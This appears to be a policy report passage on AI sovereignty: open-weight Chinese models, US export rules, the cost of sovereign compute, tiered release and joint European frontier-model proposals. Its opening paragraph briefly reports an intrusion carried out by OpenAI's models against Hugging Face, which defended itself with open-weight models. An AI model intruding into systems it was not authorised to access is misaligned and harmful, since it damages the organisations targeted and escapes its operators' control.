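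Once a dangerous model's weights are public, a government gains no protection by refusing to download them, because its enemies will have them anyway. Whether to use the model is therefore a separate question from whether the developer should have published it. Defenders may as well have the weights too. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help defend against the intrusion by OpenAI's models.

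### Whether Chinese companies will keep publishing

A fallback stays useful only if someone keeps publishing better models. Chinese models account for 50 to 60 per cent of recent adoption of new open models, and American ones for 25 to 30 per cent, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026). The institute thinks the Chinese and American governments both see open models as a way to draw other countries towards their technology. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa. A country that accepts such a package may depend on Huawei's cloud even though the model is free.

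This gives Beijing a reason to let companies publish model weights, but it could change its mind. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the government might restrict future models if someone used a Chinese one to attack Chinese interests. Beijing has already intervened to keep control of an AI company. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup that had moved from Beijing to Singapore, according to ORF Middle East. Because that order concerned a company rather than model weights, it is only indirect evidence of what Beijing would do about publication.

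The companies may also decide on their own that they can't afford to give away their best models. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, and in July 2026 investors valued it at about $65 billion, more than 600 times that revenue. Those investors will expect the company to earn much more, which is harder if other firms can run its models and sell the service. But publishing models also attracts users whom a little-known company would otherwise struggle to reach. A plausible compromise is to publish older or smaller models and sell access to the best one.

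If publication stopped tomorrow, every existing copy would keep working, but within a year the fallback would be suitable only for routine tasks.

### Washington's pressure and the July letters

The United States can also make Chinese models harder to use. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days officials in Washington were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, according to Fortune (2026). Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling an American model. The White House also accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips.

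Two groups of companies responded with open letters that week. In the first, published on 22 July, the Little Tech Association warned on behalf of 179 founders and member companies that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). The startups had a direct interest, since nearly half the companies that replied to a survey of founders backed by the investment firm Y Combinator ran most of their workloads on open-weight models.

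The association accepted stricter rules for models that Chinese companies operate when they are used in government and critical infrastructure. It opposed such rules for published Chinese models that American companies run on their own machines, unless the Chinese side kept some control, remote access or view of the data. This is a sensible test for a third country too. A hospital that sends records to Moonshot's servers gives a Chinese company its data and relies on that company to keep the service running. Running Moonshot's weights on an isolated network avoids both problems.

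Larger companies published the second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. They conceded that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

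None of the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite to policymakers that week. Microsoft says the final list had more than 270 names, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. The letter does not mention China, so a company could sign it and still support restrictions on Chinese models.

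An American ban on an open-weight model could affect users abroad, even though it could not delete the copies they already have. The US government might forbid American websites to offer the weights and American cloud companies to run them. A country could keep running the model if it had its own copy and its own chips. If it rented American chips, the same government could cut off both its fallback and its American AI service, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski treat the availability of any open model as a matter of policy.

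Washington could also make avoiding Chinese models a condition of other help. ORF Middle East expects countries that use them widely to face the kind of American scrutiny that Huawei's telephone equipment attracted. Running Kimi on an isolated network would pose little technical risk, but a Korean bank that did so might still have to persuade an American official of that when it applies for early access to an American cyber model.

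### American and European alternatives

A government that wants to avoid this exposure can use an American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo, if it accepts the longer lag. The choice of American models used to be narrower. In November 2025 The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, counted about 20 laboratories releasing high-quality models in the United States and about 20 in China, but many of the American ones were publishing smaller models under more restrictive licences. Some licences forbid particular uses, so a ministry should check the terms before an emergency.

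Ukraine is already fine-tuning Gemma, an American open-weight model from Google, to make a national language model. In a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's paper, Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer". Google cannot take back Ukraine's copy, though Ukraine still depends on Google or another developer for a better base model.

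In Europe, the French company Mistral publishes open-weight models, and a consortium of British firms has been building one that it planned to release in late 2026. Neither is likely to match the best Chinese models soon, because both have far less computing power than the leading AI developers. That may not matter for simple tasks such as summarising letters. A country could use a European or American model for ordinary public services and keep a Chinese one, on a separate network, for cyber defenders who need the extra ability. Storing a second model costs little, but testing it as well doubles the work.

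### Tiered release and the open-weight paradox

Third countries also have a stake in the debate over what developers should publish. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiered release. A developer would have to assess a model's risks before publishing it, and the results would determine how open the release could be. For instance, a developer might release a harmless model to the public immediately, but share one that could help someone run a cyberattack only with vetted institutions until better safeguards existed.

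They argue that caution is worthwhile because publication cannot be undone. Each company sets its own standard, so one can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. For example, Moonshot's figures show that its cuts left Kimi K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than a DeepSeek model that anyone could already use. Tiered release would work only if the Chinese developers took part, and no international standard requires them to.

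Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues against restricting open weights in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Most countries cannot train an advanced model, so downloading one is among the few ways they can gain some independence. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, and the countries with the fewest chips would become more dependent.

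The evidence for this comes from related cases. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions made things worse overall. Smuggled chips cost more and arrive late, and export controls are partly intended to have that effect.

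Gomes would put safeguards in the hardware instead. Chips would record what they run, or limit large unapproved jobs, under the supervision of an international body loosely modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. This could deter misuse without hiding the weights, though older chips would lack the feature. It would also weaken the fallback, because if a chip in Lisbon needs outside approval to run a model, whoever gives it can cut Portugal off again. A third country should therefore support such a scheme only if it has a say in how the body makes decisions.

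The two proposals conflict less over small models than over large ones. Özcan and colleagues object to treating all open models alike, because some of the most downloaded are about 400 times the size of others. A country with almost no AI chips can run only small models, which would usually pose the least risk and could stay freely available under a tiered system. It would lose little if developers withheld a model that needs 64 chips, although it might later miss out on smaller models trained on that model's answers.

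Germany, Japan and South Korea have more to lose from tiered release, because they have the hardware to run the largest models and would want the best one as their fallback. They could accept it more easily if their cyber agencies and hospitals qualified for the restricted tiers and received the actual weights. With only API access to a restricted model, they would still depend on the provider, which is what they had downloaded open weights to avoid.

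## Domestic computing capacity and what it protects

A health service that has stored Kimi K3 on its own drives still needs at least 64 AI chips to run it, and renting them from an American cloud company would leave it exposed to another US order. Many governments are therefore paying for what they call sovereign compute. CNAS counted more new government-backed infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. But governments use "sovereign compute" to mean several things, which protect a country against different kinds of cut-off.

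### Four meanings of sovereign compute

Sometimes "sovereign" means only that the machines are in the country. It can also mean that a domestic company or the state owns the building and the chips, or that domestic staff run the machines and control the cloud software. In the strictest sense, it means that the chips and software come from domestic suppliers.

| What is domestic | What the service should survive | What could still stop it |
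|---|---|---|
| Location | A broken undersea cable; a foreign government seizing machines on its own territory | An order to the foreign company that runs the site |
| Ownership of the building and chips | A foreign owner selling the site or moving the chips abroad | A foreign operator switching off its cloud software |
| Operation | A foreign cloud company leaving the country or obeying an order to stop | The loss of a closed model; after some years, a ban on new chips |
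| Chips and software | A ban on chip sales, repairs and updates | Local failures, such as a power cut |

Several of Australia's computing sites are only partly domestic. According to Merchant, the government's GovAI platform runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Amazon will also run a A$2 billion cloud for top-secret work, due in 2027, and the government has no alternative at that level of secrecy. In a A$7 billion partnership with OpenAI, the Australian company NEXTDC owns the building, but the models run on Microsoft's infrastructure. A few Australian companies, such as AUCloud and Vault Cloud, provide their own computing, but they are far smaller than the American companies, host no frontier models and use American chips.

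No country is fully independent of foreign suppliers. Even the United States relies on chips and chip-making equipment from abroad, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

### How American law reaches a foreign data centre

If Amazon owns a data centre in Lisbon, the American parent company controls the software, customer accounts and updates, and must obey the US government wherever its machines are. The Commerce Department could order it to stop serving a Portuguese ministry, much as it ordered Anthropic in June to stop serving foreigners. Merchant says American-run sites abroad give Washington "jurisdictional hooks". A Portuguese court could order Amazon's local subsidiary to continue, and the police could occupy the building, but neither could make engineers in the United States keep the service working.

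Some American rules also apply to chips that a foreign company owns. They cover resale to another country and transfers within the same country. They also apply to advanced chips made outside the United States if American technology played a large enough part in making them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, extended this control. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies when a data centre changes its customers, even if its current owner had no part in the original purchase. A Portuguese company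 could therefore break American law by renting out chips it already owns to such companies.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already supply more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt. Before November, American controls did not stop foreign data centres from selling Chinese companies remote access to such chips, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

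The US government can threaten to block further chip sales to a country that owns and runs its own machines, but the chips already installed will keep working.

### Who needs a licence to buy chips

Most American allies can still buy advanced chips freely. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that exports to countries outside certain control groups generally need no licence, though exporters must still check the users and the intended use. The November rule extended the licence requirement to five more countries.

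| Destination or buyer | Licence for advanced chips in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most allies, including Portugal, Germany and Japan | Generally not required |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Required since 19 November, except for companies headquartered in the United States |
| United Arab Emirates | Required, except for a list of approved organisations |
| China and other countries in the control groups | Generally required |
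| Companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, in any country | Required |

The US government says the five countries pose an unusually high risk that chips will reach unauthorized users. The exception for American companies affects who will own the computing in those countries. A Brazilian bank needs a licence to build its own cluster in São Paulo, while Microsoft can install the same chips there without one if the exporter meets the reporting rules. Brazil would then have little control over the machines on its territory.

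The Emirati rule goes further. It lets the government and two local companies, G42 and Core42, receive chips without a licence, but Covington reports that these approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless "those entities become U.S. companies". This condition presumably applies only to the two companies, since it makes little sense for a government. They could keep receiving chips without a licence by giving up the domestic ownership that was supposed to make their computing sovereign.

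Portugal's position could also change. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The commerce department threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. The rule already applies, though the department is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

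The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, along with its control category for model weights, though the department can still restrict a particular model by letter.

### What a large site costs

The European Union's planned "gigafactories" show roughly what a very large cluster would cost. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, and the European Commission expects each to need at least €4–5 billion in investment, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). That is €40,000 to €50,000 per chip, including its share of the site's cost.

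OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025 and had more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. A one-gigawatt site could therefore hold nearly 500,000 such chips and would cost €20–25 billion at the Commission's minimum price. Newer chips and new power lines could raise the cost considerably.

*The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and a co-author, compares how profitable an AI data centre would be in ten countries. It assumes that a large technology company uses its own cash to build a 100-megawatt site with GB200 chips. The model estimates the site's value over 12 years, plus what it is worth at the end, from revenue, building time, taxes and the costs of construction, equipment, electricity and staff. It averages two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection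 and one in which it starts with its own power supply.

An American site of this kind is worth about $10 billion over its life. Delay reduces that value more than any other factor in the model:

| Change | Loss in the site's value |
|---|---|
| It opens a year late | About $550 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| It loses typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| The government puts a moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |

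A new site can bring in nearly $200 million a month, and electricity costs less than 5 per cent of revenue under the model's main assumptions. So a country with expensive power can still attract data centres if it approves and connects them quickly. The paper advises governments to shorten the wait for permits and grid connections instead of subsidising a profitable industry.

The estimated time from project approval to running chips is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The estimates leave out early planning and land permits, and individual projects vary widely. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in 13 months. Colt, another American company, started running a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

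The Emirates rank first and Germany last, but the order could easily change. With a one-year delay, the United States would fall from second to fifth. The main ranking also does not account for the war with Iran. In the paper's long-war case, which adds another year's delay and raises building and insurance costs, the Emirates fall to sixth.

The researchers relied mostly on public data and say the trends are more useful than any single figure. The model also measures profit for a large technology company, so it is a good guide to where American companies will want to build. But it leaves out the value of a hospital being able to keep working during a cut-off.

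The paper's comparison of Europe with the United States does not depend on the model. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Secret or smaller sites could narrow the gap, but Europe clearly has too little capacity to train models at the pace of the leading American developers. Running a finished model for public services takes far less capacity.

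### How many chips a civil service needs

A government can estimate the number of chips it needs from its staff's use of AI on a working day:

**chips = (users × tokens per user per day × peak factor) ÷ (86,400 × tokens per second per chip × utilisation)**

There are 86,400 seconds in a day. The peak factor accounts for people working at the same time of day. If all the requests come within eight hours, the average rate in those hours is three times the daily average, and a factor of four allows for a higher rate in the busiest hour. Utilisation is the share of a chip's normal output that the operator can count on after allowing for repairs and inefficient use.

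DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) reports how fast chips ran an open-weight model with 671 billion weights in a real service. Each server had eight Nvidia H800 chips and generated about 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per chip.

Suppose a civil service has 500,000 staff, and the model writes 10,000 tokens a day for each of them, including its reasoning. That is roughly 7,500 English words. With a peak factor of four and utilisation of 50 per cent, the calculation is:

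**(500,000 × 10,000 × 4) ÷ (86,400 × 1,850 × 0.5) ≈ 250 chips**

These chips only write the answers. The model also has to read the staff's questions and documents, a step DeepSeek runs on separate servers. DeepSeek's published speeds and daily totals imply about three chips for reading to every four for writing. At that ratio, the civil service would need about 430 chips in total, or 500 with some spares.

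Five hundred chips would cost €20–25 million at the Commission's price. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip, and a second site in case of fire would double the cost. The 500 chips would draw about one megawatt at Abilene's ratio of about two kilowatts per chip. The electricity to run them all year would cost about €0.9 million at €100 per megawatt-hour.

The result depends heavily on how people use the model. The next table leaves out spares and assumes €45,000 per chip.

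| Tokens written per user per day | Example of use | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | A few short letters | 90 | €4 million |
| 10,000 | Regular drafting and summaries | 430 | €19 million |
| 100,000 | Agents working for much of the day | 4,300 | €190 million |

The speed is also uncertain. Kimi K3 has about four times as many weights as DeepSeek's model and would probably run more slowly on the same chips, while newer chips are faster. But even if the civil service needed three times as many chips, the total would be 1,500, compared with the 100,000 at Abilene. A government can therefore keep its offices working for a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training cluster, if that is all it wants.

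### What governments have built

National programmes are much larger on paper than in operation. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building gigafactories. Abilene received its first chips the same month and had about 100,000 running by the end of the year. The Commission did not open its formal call for bids until 30 July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the Commission wanted up to seven sites for about €30 billion, two-thirds of it from private investors, but only about €1 billion was committed. Nobody had bid by 22 October, so the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).

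Europe has working supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER, in Germany, came fifth in November's TOP500, a ranking based on a scientific computing test. Another very large machine, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027. The EU also funds 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers, though some are still under development. Stan writes that a gigafactory would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU. This suggests that the data centre is as powerful as about 25,000 of the chips planned for a gigafactory, many more than a civil service would need for ordinary office work. But these machines already have users, so a government would need an agreement that gives essential services priority in an emergency.

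The United Arab Emirates has moved faster. It is building a one-gigawatt data centre as part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Its agreement with Washington allowed imports of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, and the first batch arrived in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Abu Dhabi's government cloud is already working, but Oracle provides and runs it, so an order to Oracle could still stop it.

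Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for nearly two-thirds of the public investment in CNAS's index. These totals combine plans and signed contracts with money already spent, so they do not show how much computing capacity Japan has running. By 2023, cloud regions in both Japan and India had training chips. India also has Colt's site in Mumbai. Slow construction in India helps explain why Carnegie's model ranks the country fifth; it would rank second if it could build a year faster. Kenya's planned one-gigawatt site has reportedly stalled.

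Most of these programmes have foreign partners. CNAS found in April that about 70 per cent of the infrastructure and model projects it tracked had one. By its August update the share had fallen to 63 per cent. Four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner then involved an American company, which is about half of all the projects tracked. The fall in foreign partnerships may mean that governments are relying more on domestic suppliers, but CNAS can count only the partners that projects disclose.

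### Shared capacity for poorer countries

A small country would waste much of a cluster built for it alone. With 20,000 civil servants and the same use per person, it would need about 17 chips, far fewer than Kimi K3 requires. Three such countries could share 64 chips with a few to spare. Each could instead choose a smaller model, but buying chips together would let them run a better one for the same money.

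Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy includes pooling computing capacity within a region when countries cannot build enough alone. Chatham House, a London think tank, also expects middle powers to struggle to meet demand unless they share resources.

The University of Cape Town is setting up one example, the African Compute Initiative. It aims to serve about 100 researchers in its first year and 300 at five or more institutions by its third. Its equipment grant of about $4.2 million would buy fewer than 100 chips at the Commission's price. That might be enough to run one copy of Kimi K3, but not to serve several national governments as well.

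Countries that share computing capacity become dependent on the country that hosts it. In a crisis, the host government might keep the chips for its own hospitals. The members could reduce this risk by placing machines in two countries and fixing each member's share by treaty. They would also need reliable network connections between members, because a broken cable could cut off every member that hosts no machines.

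### Whether domestic compute only moves the dependence

CNAS argues that national data centres only shift a country's exposure to American technology "from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". Merchant makes the same point about Australia, and adds that the country would lose the savings from buying a complete service from a very large provider.

This is a strong objection to any claim of full independence. But losing a chip supplier would do much less immediate damage than losing a cloud service, because Portugal could keep using the chips it already had. Companies usually replace AI servers after three to six years, so the government would have time to negotiate or find another supplier. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 430 of a reserve of 500 would still work after three years, enough for the civil service in the example.

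Chatham House says domestic data centres bring "partial sovereignty gains", even when they use foreign parts. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise think countries can control how models are run, but not train them at the leaders' pace. Merchant accepts that sensitive government and commercial work needs domestic computing, but thinks meeting all of Australia's needs this way would be inefficient and probably infeasible.

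How much computing capacity a country should build depends on how much AI its people use. At the civil servants' rate of 10,000 tokens a day, five million workers would need about 4,300 chips, costing about €190 million. If each worker used ten times as much, the country would need 43,000 chips, costing nearly €2 billion, and would have to replace them every few years. Most of that capacity would protect work that could wait or continue without AI for a while.

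A modest reserve for hospitals, emergency services, tax offices and cyber defence is much easier to justify. It would have to run an open-weight model, or a closed one whose developer had agreed to supply the weights, and domestic staff would need full control of the machines. The government could use the reserve every day for routine work, so the chips would not sit idle and the staff would know the system works. In an emergency, essential services would take over that capacity. The government could buy some of the chips every year or two, so that part of the reserve would still be fairly new if the United States stopped sales.

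## Building a frontier model jointly

Every other remedy works only as long as somebody abroad allows it, whether that is the US government, an American developer or the companies that publish open-weight models. If Portugal and its allies trained a frontier model themselves, they would hold the weights and know how to build the next version.

Even Leicht (2026), who would rather bargain with the Americans, argues in *The Moonshot* that a country needs its own frontier model at almost any price if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and nobody can rely on the US government to share them. But he doubts whether both conditions hold.

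### The Galileo precedent

Europe has already built its own version of a technology that the United States controlled. The US military runs the satellite navigation system GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the signal less accurate for civilians. European governments wanted a system that Washington could not degrade or switch off, and in 2002 they agreed to develop Galileo. The Pentagon objected that Galileo's signals could interfere with military GPS, and the two sides settled the dispute in 2004. Talks with private investors collapsed in 2007, so the EU itself paid for the system. Galileo began its first services in 2016.

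Galileo shows that European governments can finish a strategic project despite American objections and without private money. It took 14 years, but a navigation signal stays useful for decades. A frontier model can fall behind within months, so one that took as long as Galileo would be worthless. Leicht estimates that a frontier project would cost roughly 50 times as much as Galileo, which cost about €10 billion. The project would also need American-designed chips.

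Galileo also shows that a joint project creates a new dependence on the other members. Britain helped build the system but lost access to its encrypted government service when it left the EU.

### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis, Barry and 27 co-authors, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposed a joint project in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a memo linked to Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Their economic argument is that running a model costs more as the number of users rises, but training it costs the same whether one country uses it or 20 do. Countries that share the cost of training can therefore afford a better model than any of them could alone.

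The partners would need much more computing power to catch up with the United States. According to the memo, the other G7 countries together had AI chips equivalent to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100s in October 2025, while the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000. The memo's projection was that five EU gigafactories would each add at least 100,000 chips by 2027, but the EU was still inviting bids for the gigafactories in late 2026.

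The evidence on talent is more encouraging. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. This includes people such as Canadians at American laboratories, so the figure shows how many researchers the project could try to recruit, not how many would join. Citation counts are also a poor measure of who can manage a huge training run.

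Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint project with a few core sites, run by leaders who are free to make daily decisions. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and might receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. The project would also bet on new research methods instead of trying to match American spending. Leicht thinks this bet is too risky because a company with more chips and researchers would probably find any better method first, so he would copy the approach that already works.

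### Why delay is expensive

Copying that approach gets more expensive every year. The Oxford memo projects past trends forward:

| Year | Most expensive training run | Most expensive computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

In this projection, the cost of a leading training run grows 2.4-fold a year, or about 14-fold in three years. A coalition that budgeted for today's best model and then spent three years negotiating would have about 7 per cent of the money needed for a leading run. According to the memo, its underlying data are unreliable, and Woodward and Rogoyski give a range of two to three and a half times a year. Even at the lower rate, the cost would rise eightfold in three years.

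Besides the final training run, developers pay for experiments, failed attempts and the AI agents that write much of their code. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that starting his project six months later would add at least $100 billion to its cost.

### Leicht's $500 billion project

Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later. He expects those three to try their luck with Washington first. The members would fund a company run like an American AI laboratory, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it. He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years:

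| Item | Cost | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, using 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political support | $80 billion | Help with energy bills, payments to host regions and compensation for people harmed by AI |
| Staff | $65 billion | About seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other employees |
| Existing AI companies | $25 billion | Useful teams, data and technology from companies such as Mistral and Cohere |
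| Temporary computing | $25 billion | Rented chips and government supercomputers until the new sites open |
| Energy | $13 billion | Electricity, grid improvements and new power plants |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | American coding agents for the first 18 months |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, but Leicht calls them informed guesses and says he is no expert on chips or data centres. He allows nearly $100,000 per chip, including its share of the building. That is about twice the European Commission's minimum for a gigafactory, partly because he expects an inexperienced buyer to pay more. His $3 billion for electricity looks too low. At €100 per megawatt-hour, it would cover the full 5–6 gigawatts for only about seven months. Correcting that would add several billion dollars, which is small relative to the total.

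The coalition could afford $125 billion a year, which is about 0.5 per cent of the roughly $25 trillion that the EU, Canada and Australia together produce annually. Portugal's share would be about $1.7 billion a year. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, the cost would fall to about 0.35 per cent of combined output. By comparison, NATO members have promised to spend 3.5 per cent of output on core defence by 2035.

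Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest over $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. The joint project would spend slightly less each year than the average for these five companies. It could manage with less because it would have few customers to serve at first.

Actual European commitments are far smaller than either figure. The European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture, is starting with just over €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that seven countries would contribute 100 million chip-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, compared with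 Leicht's 3 million. The lab plans to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, so it is closer to the Oxford memo's research bets than to Leicht's project.

The EU is also considering a €50 billion fund for technologies including AI and quantum computing, according to *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even if the whole fund went to AI, it would cover only about a tenth of Leicht's budget.

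### Moving an American laboratory

Attracting an existing laboratory would save years of work. Some Europeans suggested inviting Anthropic to move after its dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026. Leicht replied in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that Europe could not supply enough computing power. Anthropic was bringing about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips into use, while the EU's entire network of public supercomputers had roughly 57,000 AI processors. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares in the United States, where investors have more money for AI.

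The US government could also stop an AI company from leaving. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that moving chips abroad is an export, so the president could block it under existing rules. The government could also use emergency economic powers to freeze the company's money and stop it from transferring its model weights. Neither step needs a vote in Congress. A company that abandoned its American assets would lose most of its computing power and its access to American banks.

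Leicht warns that even a public offer could do harm, because Anthropic would have to reject it loudly to avoid retaliation. He suggests attracting part of a laboratory's work instead, with government contracts, pension fund investment and copyright rules that make training easier. This could give the host country some leverage, but the US government would still control the parent company.

Researchers can leave more easily than companies, and they take with them their knowledge of how to train models. Leicht's project depends on hiring them, though he expects hiring to become less useful as laboratories share fewer secrets among their staff. Redwood Research doubts that what researchers can remember would be enough to compete with the American companies. Even a very well-paid team might therefore need a long time to catch up.

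### Training in several countries at once

Developers usually train a model at one site because the chips must exchange results after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. Few places in Europe could supply enough electricity for a frontier run, but distributed training spreads the work over several data centres.

In a method called DiLoCo, data centres in Portugal, France and Finland would start with identical copies of a model. Each would train its copy on different data for, say, 100 steps and then calculate how much its weights had changed. A coordinating computer would average the changes:

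**average change = (Portugal's change + France's change + Finland's change) ÷ 3**

The computer would update the shared model using this average and the direction of earlier changes. The three sites would then start another round from the new weights. Exchanging results every 100 steps instead of every step cuts data traffic to about a hundredth.

In the original method, a breakdown in Finland could leave the other sites waiting. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) solved this by letting the coordinator continue once enough sites have sent their results. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a single tightly connected system used 40 per cent of its capacity productively, while one divided into 16 groups used 86 per cent. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, but the resulting models performed about as well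 as those trained the ordinary way.

The largest demonstrations are still far below frontier scale. The method trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Kimi K3 has more than 230 times as many weights. At one byte per weight, a link of five gigabits per second can send a full copy of the smaller model in about 19 seconds and of Kimi K3 in 75 minutes. A larger project would need faster links or longer gaps between exchanges.

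Researchers planned a European test that would train a 14-billion-weight model on 11 trillion tokens, using at least three public computing centres, according to the slides for *BOOM scaling laws workshop 2025* (2025). By the usual rule of thumb, that run would take about a hundredth of California's computing threshold for frontier models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest runs over the ordinary internet, by volunteers and startups, had used about a thousandth of the computing of a frontier model. A government project with large data centres and dedicated cables should do better, but nobody has yet shown that it can reach the frontier.

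*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, RAND, 2026) concluded that distributed training would help most with securing electricity and political agreement. Power companies are more willing to supply several medium-sized sites than one enormous one, and the sites can apply for grid connections in different countries at the same time. Agreement would be easier because more members would get a data centre.

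But distributed training does not create more chips. Europe had the equivalent of about 123,000 H100s in operation at the start of 2026, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. RAND expects Europe to reach 3.2 million by 2030 if all confirmed and likely projects go ahead, and the United States to reach at least 19.4 million. A Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, so Leicht's project would need nearly twice as much computing power as RAND expects all of Europe to have by 2030.

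Leicht hopes to have a frontier model about two years after launch. But *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario, projects that most new European capacity would arrive in 2030 or 2031 even if governments had decided to build it in 2026. Sites in Australia or Canada might open sooner, and rented chips would help, but two years still looks very optimistic.

### Settling for a fast follower

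A cheaper project could aim to stay a few months behind the frontier. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, was already behind its American competitors in June, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026), and no other European company was close.

Leicht explains that a fast follower can work in two ways. An independent follower does its own research and reaches each level of capability later. A dependent follower studies the leaders' newest models, works out how to imitate them and may use their answers for distillation. The dependent approach saves a lot of research but requires access to the models. If the US government reserved them for its own agencies and selected companies, the follower would have nothing to copy and could fall further behind just when its country had also lost access.

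An independent follower could survive a cut-off. Leicht thinks it would cost almost as much as a frontier developer, but that may be too pessimistic. If the cost of leading training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, a run the size of the previous year's leading run costs about 42 per cent as much as the current one. Spending on salaries and experiments would probably fall by less, so staying a year behind might save a good deal, but the project would still be expensive.

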